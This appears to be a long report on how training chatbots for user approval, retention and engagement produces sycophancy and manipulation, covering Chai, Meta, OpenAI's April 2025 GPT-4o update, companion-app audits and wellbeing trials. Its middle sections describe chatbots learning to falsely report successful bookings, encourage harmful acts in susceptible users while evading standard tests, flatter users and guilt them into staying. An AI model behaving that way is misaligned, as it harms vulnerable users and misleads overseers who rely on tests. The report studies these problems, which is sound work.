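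Meta's method differed in part from Chai's. Its main reward model learned from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether a person would write again within ten minutes. It used these only to help select training examples, because it considered them too easy to exploit for direct reinforcement learning. For instance, users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained on thumbs up may learn to flatter.

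This kind of training can go wrong even by the company's own standard. The reward model scored one version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high share, yet depth fell by 2.9% and the new version used far more emojis. The team concluded that it had trained too hard to raise an imperfect score, and set a limit for later versions. Nie and colleagues report checks on safety and on how well characters follow instructions, but no measure of users' wellbeing.

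### Were longer conversations simply better ones?

People usually talk longer to someone who is interesting, and much of Chai's early gain probably came from better replies. GPT-J was a weak model by later standards, so choosing the best of four attempts would have removed a lot of nonsense. Every reward model in the main test reduced retries by about 8%, so users were less often dissatisfied. Users also came back more weeks later, which would probably have happened less if the chatbot had only made it awkward to leave.

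But the reward model that produced the longest conversations did not bring the most people back, which suggests that length did not simply reflect quality. A reward model trained to predict retries hardly lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in retention. Some of the extra conversation in the continuation group was apparently worth little to users, or even put them off, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people continue on impulse. The star ratings also suggest that length and quality differ, since a reward model trained to predict four-star replies had no clear effect on length. Each second of delay in replying shortened conversations by about 3%, though the content of the replies was the same.

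Retention is a better guide than conversation length, but it too can reward dependence. *SAGE* (2026) defends using it, and describes how Slingshot AI tunes the instructions of Ash, a mental health chatbot, mainly to increase the share of users who return the next day. Clinical questionnaires are burdensome and many people never complete them, whereas the system records returns automatically. Ash users who engaged more also tended to see a greater improvement in symptoms of depression, so *SAGE* treats retention as an adequate substitute for the questionnaires.

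That association may not mean that engagement helped, since people who aren't getting better may be the ones who quit. It may also weaken once a company starts selecting for retention, because a new version could bring people back for some other reason. It also may not hold for companions sold as friends or partners. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions, though these people may have turned to companions because they already felt worse.

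The benign explanation probably also weakens as models improve. Filtering for engagement mostly removes nonsense when one candidate reply in four is gibberish, but when all four are fluent and kind, it favors the one that most strongly invites an answer. The choice of signal then matters a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chatbot trained heavily on users' "love" reactions began ending conversations unnecessarily, the opposite of what Chai's continuation labels would encourage.

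Chai could have partly settled the question in 2023. It had already randomly assigned people to groups of 10,000 and followed them for a month, so it only needed to ask a sample of each group how they were doing.

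## General chatbots trained on user approval and return visits, 2023 to 2026

Chai published its method for making conversations longer and said that engagement was the goal. The companies behind general assistants such as ChatGPT usually describe other aims, perhaps sincerely. But commercial pressure can shape a model's behavior even if nobody tells it to manipulate people. This can happen when a company rewards the model for responses users approve of, or keeps whichever version brings more users back.

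### From a business metric to a model

Using people's ratings as a reward is the most direct way that training can produce sycophancy, and Luka admits that votes on Replika's replies can have this effect. A company can also use A/B tests to choose which version to release. If a few candidates happen to be more flattering and people return to them more often, the company will release one of them and start the next round of training from it, even if it used no ratings from users.

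The company can also change the product without retraining the model. In a *system prompt*, the instructions it places before each conversation, it can tell the model to use a warmer tone or ask a follow-up question. Features such as memory and notifications can strengthen a user's habit of returning.

| Route | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Ratings used as a reward | The reward signals and their weights, and a comparison of the same model trained with and without users' ratings |
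| A/B tests that choose the version | Results for every candidate, including the rejected ones, and a record of why staff chose the winner |
| Instructions and features added later | Past and present system prompts, and tests of the product with each feature on and off |

Conversations alone can't show which route produced a behaviour. A chatbot may end every reply with a question because such replies earned good ratings, because that version won an A/B test, or because the system prompt contains an instruction to do so.

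### An experiment with simulated approval

To find out what training on approval can do, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe and trained it further on thumbs up and thumbs down. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, training made replies that had earned a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely, and the updated chatbot then went into the next round. The researchers set up four situations:

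| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs | Support for giving in to it | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about an error | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
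| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice that led them to try it and enjoy it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot had produced almost none outside the conversations about risky actions. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the original chatbot.

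In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward them. The background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. It still singled out the 2% when the notes did not call them gullible.

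An example with invented numbers shows why training produces this. Suppose 70% of ordinary users give a thumbs-up to sensible advice and only 5% to encouragement, while 20% of susceptible users give one to sensible advice and 90% to encouragement.

| Strategy | Average approval if 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 69.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 6.7% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 70.4% |

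Treating the two groups differently earns the most approval, so training tends to teach the model to do this if anything in the conversation distinguishes the groups. Average approval rises by only 1.4 points, which would look to the company like a slightly better product.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. But they made the chatbot look less harmful on standard tests, which could give a company false confidence.

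The other approach was to have a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but not always. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed many of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped reporting false successes, which the filter could recognise, and instead steered users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

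Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no effect from the training, and none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. A chatbot that misbehaves only with certain users can pass any test that doesn't include them. Reading the chatbot's reasoning may not help much either, because when the researchers had the trained chatbot write it out before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

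The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They acknowledge that the setting about risky actions is unrealistic. They also trained the chatbot only on situations where a bad reply could earn approval, which are presumably a small share of real conversations. So the results show what can happen if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do.

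### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, a milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

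OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals that score, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

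A modest change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for two-fifths, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. (These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not give the real weights.)

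Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, and users liked it in A/B tests. Some of the staff who test models by talking to them said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which eased much of the problem within hours. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to treat problems with personality or honesty as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and an optional trial phase. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

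Later reporting showed that return visits had also played a part. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023, OpenAI had begun tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and by April 2025 daily and weekly return rates were an important measure of success. Staff narrowed the candidates for that month's update to a handful and tested those on users. Four employees said that people preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI chose HH for the April update. OpenAI's own account mentions only "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure.

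The two accounts also differ on what staff knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. Each side has a reason to favor its version, because a clear warning would reflect badly on OpenAI and vindicate the employees who lost the argument.

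It is also uncertain how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was already sycophantic, as the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged when he complained about the last couple of updates. If the signal was new in April, it can't explain that version's sycophancy. The best evidence of the signal's effect would be a comparison of models trained with and without it, but neither of OpenAI's accounts includes one.

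Some OpenAI staff had worried about attachment years before. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, Replika was running on OpenAI's language model, and some of its users wrote that they needed their companions to help them manage depression or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI employees argued over whether to allow this use, and the two companies eventually stopped working together.

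### Do people return to flattery?

HH differed from its rivals in many ways, so its success doesn't prove that flattery brought people back. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly.

They first measured how often 11 widely used models side with the user. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged that the poster behaved badly, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. Across all three sets of questions, models endorsed people's actions "49% more often" than humans did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit cases was zero by design, which makes a ratio impossible to calculate.

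Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared replies that endorsed the user's actions with replies that criticised them. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict in which the Reddit forum had blamed them, and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing replies, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

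| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

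In the live chat, endorsing replies made people 25% more convinced that they were right, 10% less willing to repair the relationship and 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had read endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how people judged the conflict. Nor did telling them that a human had written the reply, though they trusted supposed human advisers more. Making a chatbot sound less friendly, or labelling it clearly as AI, may therefore do little to reduce this kind of influence.

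The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. A tactful reply that took both sides seriously might have been as popular as a flattering one. In the live chat, nobody independently judged who was right, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and a stated intention to return, measured straight after the conversation, not to a lasting habit.

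Still, if people act even partly on their intentions, a company that compared these two chatbots on return visits would probably choose the flattering one. The harm would be to a friendship or a marriage outside the app, where the company doesn't measure anything.

### How Meta trained its characters

Meta's process for its user-made characters combined all three routes, and Nie and colleagues describe it in enough detail to follow each one. Every new version went through roughly the same loop:

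1. Meta logged users' conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and drew a varied sample in which no character could supply more than 3%.
2. Annotators compared possible replies, chose the more engaging one and rewrote poor ones.
3. The team trained a reward model on these choices.
4. Chat models wrote several replies to real users' messages. The highest-scoring reply became a training example if it passed a threshold. Predictions of whether the user would carry on or give a thumbs-up also helped to rank the replies.
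5. The team trained a new chatbot on these and other examples, then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores further.
6. If the new version passed the internal checks, it went to about 10% of traffic for a week, while another 10% kept the existing version.

The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and training fits the scores to the annotators' choices with a standard formula:

**P(annotators prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

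If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the formula predicts that annotators will prefer A about 73% of the time.

For the final test, the team used two measures of engagement. Depth appears to count messages sent:

**breadth = average share of days on which each person in the group used the characters**

**depth = total messages sent ÷ number of people who sent any**

Depth rises by the same amount whether one person sends 1,000 more messages or 100 people each send ten more. The heaviest users' messages therefore count in full, whereas Chai left its longest conversations out of its averages.

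| Version and release | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8, August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9, September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10, September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11, October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12, November 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13, January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14, February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15, March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Meta counts seven of these eight versions as improvements on both measures, but by its own figures only six were, and only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved both by more than the margin of error. If all the gains lasted and built on one another, breadth would still have risen by about a fifth and depth by about three-quarters in eight months. But a week-long test is too short to tell whether they lasted, and some of the extra use may have come from curiosity about a new version.

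The team did not use its predictions of users' behaviour directly in reinforcement learning, but that behaviour still influenced training because the team used A/B tests to help decide how to train as well as which version to keep. In one test, training on recent conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%. In another, a different reinforcement learning method raised breadth by 1.5%.

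Version 10 could also send a picture without being asked when the model judged that one would improve the conversation. Nie and colleagues call this feature the main reason for that version's gain in breadth, though they made other changes at the same time.

To find difficult conversations for training, the team considered picking those whose replies had the lowest average scores. Because long conversations score lower, this would have made roleplay and romance four times as common in the sample as they should have been, which could have unintentionally pushed the training towards intimacy. The team instead chose conversations whose possible replies varied most in score.

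The safeguards mainly concern unsafe content and private data. Automated classifiers check users' messages, the chatbot's replies, and characters when people create or change them. Anything that fails a required rule is blocked, and human reviewers look at doubtful or reported characters. Before each release, testers try to provoke unsafe replies. These checks can stop a character from giving dangerous instructions, but they may not stop it from making a lonely person feel guilty about going to bed.

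Another safeguard protects engagement. After version 12 failed, the team decided that the reward model should score a new version's replies higher than the old version's no more than 65% of the time. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to this limit. But version 14 reached 68.1% on users' conversations and was one of the most successful versions, so the limit seems to be a rough guide at best.

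The team also found that the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and that preachy replies became rarer. Most users would probably welcome both changes, but a chatbot that is always positive and never lectures may also be less willing to tell people they are wrong. The team lists no reply characteristic that measures sycophancy.

### What companies say they aim for

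By August 2025, OpenAI was describing its goals in terms that seemed to rule out this kind of training. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The same day, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

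OpenAI also says in the statement that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a reasonable measure for somebody who wants help with spreadsheets, but a worse one for somebody who uses ChatGPT as a companion, whose return visits can also reflect dependence.

Increasing return visits soon became more urgent for OpenAI. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that month, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Staff therefore had a target and a deadline for one of the measures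 that had favoured HH. The memo does not show that OpenAI made the chatbot more flattering, since the company could also pursue that goal with better search or faster answers.

Anthropic has published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character it wants its chatbot Claude to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in it that the document plays a crucial role in training. Claude uses the document's principles to criticise and revise its own replies during training, so the company does not rely only on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). In Anthropic's summary, honesty and avoiding harm generally come before helpfulness when they conflict.

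This method should make training less sensitive to what users like. It would not by itself stop a company from using A/B tests to choose the version people return to most.

Anthropic also states that Claude should avoid sycophancy and "fostering excessive engagement", and it has published some evidence of how far Claude falls short. Using an automated classifier, the company found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Publishing unflattering figures makes the stated aim more credible. The figures are not comparable with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, because that study chose cases in which the user was in the wrong.

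Outsiders can check some of this by reading the published aims, seeing whether break reminders appear and putting the same questions to successive versions of a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic without needing either company's help. But the simulated experiment suggests such tests should also include long conversations with people who seem dependent or easily led, since a chatbot may treat such people differently.

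Only the companies can see the reward signals, the weight given to each, and the A/B results behind each release. Most public information about these comes from a company explaining a failure, employees talking to reporters, or researchers at Meta describing work they considered successful. Outsiders also can't rerun Anthropic's classifier on the private conversations behind its figures.

The most revealing records would cover releases where users returned more often to one version but another did better on a sycophancy test. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025. Its testers had doubts about the version that users liked, but the company released it.

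## Audits of companion apps and trials of their effects, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have tested companion apps and general assistants by talking to them and recording the replies, which anyone can do. Others have studied how the conversations affect people, usually by giving volunteers different chatbots to use for a few weeks.

### How apps respond to a goodbye

When a user says goodbye, an app that earns money from use has a last chance to keep the conversation going. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that between 11% and 20% of users say goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set. On some apps, more than half say goodbye after longer conversations.

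*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. The research team, led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, used a language model to play the user. After four messages from each side, the team sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app, starting afresh each time so that the app could not draw on earlier conversations. The study describes its 1,200 farewells as real, although the users were simulated and only the apps' replies were real.

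Two people sorted the replies and found six tactics that the researchers call emotional manipulation:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that the companion will suffer | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
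| Offering something to stay for | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Refusing to let the user go | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on talking | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. Apps differed widely in how often they used any of them:

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
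| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Early coverage of the study put the overall rate of manipulative replies at 43%, while later accounts give 37%. The lower figure comes from the latest version, where 374 of 1,000 replies were counted as manipulative. That total excludes Flourish, a wellness app, whose 200 replies would bring the rate down to 31%. The latest version still says "nearly half" in its closing discussion, probably left over from the earlier figure.

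These replies vary a lot in severity. The most common tactic includes lines such as "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might well say. A character who grabs the user's arm may be following the conventions of romantic fiction, though the test conversations were casual.

The audit also can't show why the apps behave this way. Developers may have asked for clingy farewells in the system prompt, or training for engagement may have favoured them. The model may also have learned them from novels, where characters often linger after saying goodbye. Chai openly trains for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics, which weakens the case for training as the cause. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave politely, but it was built for a different purpose and probably differs in its model and instructions too, so the comparison does not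 isolate the effect of commercial pressure.

### What clingy goodbyes do to users

The team then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and then had to send it a goodbye. The chatbot answered with a plain farewell or with one of five manipulative replies from the audit. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two:

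| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refusing to let the user go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| The companion will suffer | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

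The study's best-known result is that these tactics raise engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure comes from the "one more thing" reply, which increased messages from 0.23 to 3.6 per person and added 82 seconds to the time people spent. The relative increase in messages is large mainly because hardly anyone writes again after a plain farewell.

The "one more thing" reply drew extra messages by making people curious. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. All five tactics also made some people angry enough to answer back, usually briefly. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 43% of them, the person was polite, like the one who told a pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough." In three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

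In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not seem to depend on an existing attachment.

The tactics can lose a company customers. When the chatbot refused to let people go or claimed to need them, they were much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and say that the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" reply had no measurable effect of this kind. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at noticing this tactic. Participants in the experiment did rate it as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but that did not put them off the app. De Freitas also reports that the tactic is less effective on people who sense an intention to manipulate them.

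A company that compared these replies in an A/B test would probably keep the curiosity hook, because it kept people chatting longest without making them want to quit. But each participant saw only one such reply, from a chatbot they had just started using. Curiosity hooks may become tiresome when they appear every night, as Facebook's excess notifications did, while guilt may well work better on someone who has been attached to a companion for a year than on someone who has used it for 15 minutes.

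### Benchmarks of companion behaviour

An audit like this takes a lot of manual work, so researchers have also built benchmarks, standard tests they can rerun on each new model. For the *INTIMA* benchmark, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 messages like those attached users send and checked whether models' replies reinforced companionship, kept a boundary or did neither. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in every model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

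A single message cannot show what happens as attachment grows over a conversation. To test this, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, had a language model play four users, including a student and a recently widowed retiree, who begin with ordinary requests. In some conversations, the user gradually treats the chatbot as a person, becomes attached to it or hands decisions over to it. In others the user does all of these, and in control conversations none. Each conversation lasts up to 12 exchanges. Language models then score the replies on several behaviours, from 0 for keeping a boundary, through 1 for neutral, to 3 for actively reinforcing the attachment. Eight models took part in 100 conversations each:

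| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
| An older fast version of Grok | 0.99 |

The highest average is only about neutral, but the averages include the control conversations. When the user escalated in every way at once, Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models scored above 1.5 by the twelfth exchange. Grok 4.1 told one increasingly dependent user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

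Models from the same company scored similarly whatever their size, and Singh and colleagues suspect that each company's training is the reason. The size of the gaps between companies is less certain. The main judge was a Claude model that had also played the user, and the two Claude models got the best scores. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order, but its highest average was 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the main judge. The two judges' scores also led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 tests of whether a given kind of pressure had raised a model's score.

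All eight are general assistants that people could use for free in April 2026. *CompanionBench* (2026) also covers models made for role-play, and tries to distinguish real support from a show of warmth. The role-play models ranked near the bottom, although they were highly immersive. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compares models with people. In at least one type of conversation, the models showed more behaviour aimed at retention or engagement than people did.

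Benchmarks do not measure whether such behaviour is profitable. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) offers indirect evidence from real conversations. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. If that held more widely, a company that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations could unintentionally train it to encourage romance. But people may also be more likely to express romantic interest in conversations they already want to continue.

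### When companions relieve loneliness

Companions can also make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments that found this effect both after a single conversation and over a week. Talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People seemed to benefit because they felt heard. De Freitas and his team had found that companions could reduce loneliness before they studied goodbyes.

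A stranger is a fairly undemanding comparison, however. In another study in the review, texting daily with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting daily with a randomly chosen peer. The humans may have had an advantage because they had met briefly in person beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The review also cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion ended up with better wellbeing than those who were not.

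Other trials have found little effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, but the companion group reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks. This might mean the companion encouraged them to be sociable, or that it left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

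Evidence on older people is especially thin. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials with 190 participants and finds no significant reduction in loneliness. The margin of error runs from a reduction of 2.57 standard deviations to an increase of 1.23, so the agents could greatly reduce loneliness or make it much worse.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

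OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

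By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year might explain either change.

People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. After adjusting for time spent, its users scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence and 0.03 points lower on a four-point scale of loneliness. This is some evidence that a more expressive companion doesn't necessarily create more dependence. But the voice made people talk for longer, so adjusting for time removes part of its effect, and random assignment no longer fully protects the comparison from bias. The advantages of both voices shrank or disappeared among heavy users.

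Participants who chose to talk longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end of the month, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. Daily use was most strongly linked to dependence. The trial provides little evidence about heavy use, because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, well below even the lower figure of 80 minutes for Character.AI. Dependence was also low early in the trial, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

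### Liking it less and wanting it more

If people value a companion less over time but find it harder to give up, a company can keep them as customers without continuing to please them. Researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions looked for this pattern in two trials with 3,534 British adults (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

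They needed chatbots that differed in how much they sought a relationship but were otherwise alike. As a language model writes, it represents the conversation internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, a direction in those numbers that makes replies more personal, with more humour, claims of feelings and interest in the user. They then added it to the model in different amounts:

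**adjusted state = original state + λ × relationship-seeking direction**

The chatbot was very warm at λ = 1, behaved as usual at λ = 0, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. In the main trial, 2,028 people each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half of the conversations were meant to be about emotional topics and the rest about politics.

The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones. The first six rows are averages or final results in points on a 100-point scale, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD):

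| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it | +7.4 |
| How likeable people found it | +5.4 |
| How helpful people found it | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

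In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. People also felt less understood as the month went on. They became sadder at the end of conversations, and this sadness rose faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

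Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they became sadder when conversations ended but liked the chatbot less. They estimate that this happens to one extra person for every 23 who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. For warm chatbots used for emotional conversations, the estimate is one extra person in 11, or about 9 points. The classification depends only on whether each person's ratings rose or fell, so these figures are not rates of addiction. Another 45% liked the chatbot more and also became sadder when conversations ended, as people might with a new friend.

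The wellbeing result is more worrying for companies that sell emotional support. People who talked about emotional matters for a month had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who talked about politics. The politics group also did better than people in a separate trial who had only one conversation, at the start of the month, while the emotional group did about the same as them. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to improve emotional health rather than harmed it. But the researchers did not assign people randomly between the two trials, and neither trial included a group that did not use AI.

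Both appeal and attachment were highest at a moderate warmth of λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so a company could still increase both by making its chatbot somewhat warmer. A company that relies on ratings from single conversations may also overestimate the benefit of warmth, because the appeal is strongest in those conversations.

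It is unclear whether this would lead to more use. The trial fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so the researchers had to measure "wanting" mainly from what people said about it. They also tested behaviour once, by letting people say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time. Of those in the month-long trial, 44% did so, making them about twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked to it once.

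### A year on Character.AI

A relationship with a companion app may last years, so four weeks is a short time to study it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be still using the app. Using chatbots mainly for companionship did not predict continued use, which is a little surprising if companionship keeps customers.

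People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who did had somewhat lower wellbeing at that point. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link. Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. The estimated effects are small. Early use one standard deviation above average predicted wellbeing 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use.

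Zhang and colleagues think chatbots may displace human company. Their data fit that explanation, but they measured later use, human contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so people may instead have lost touch with their friends first and then turned to a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

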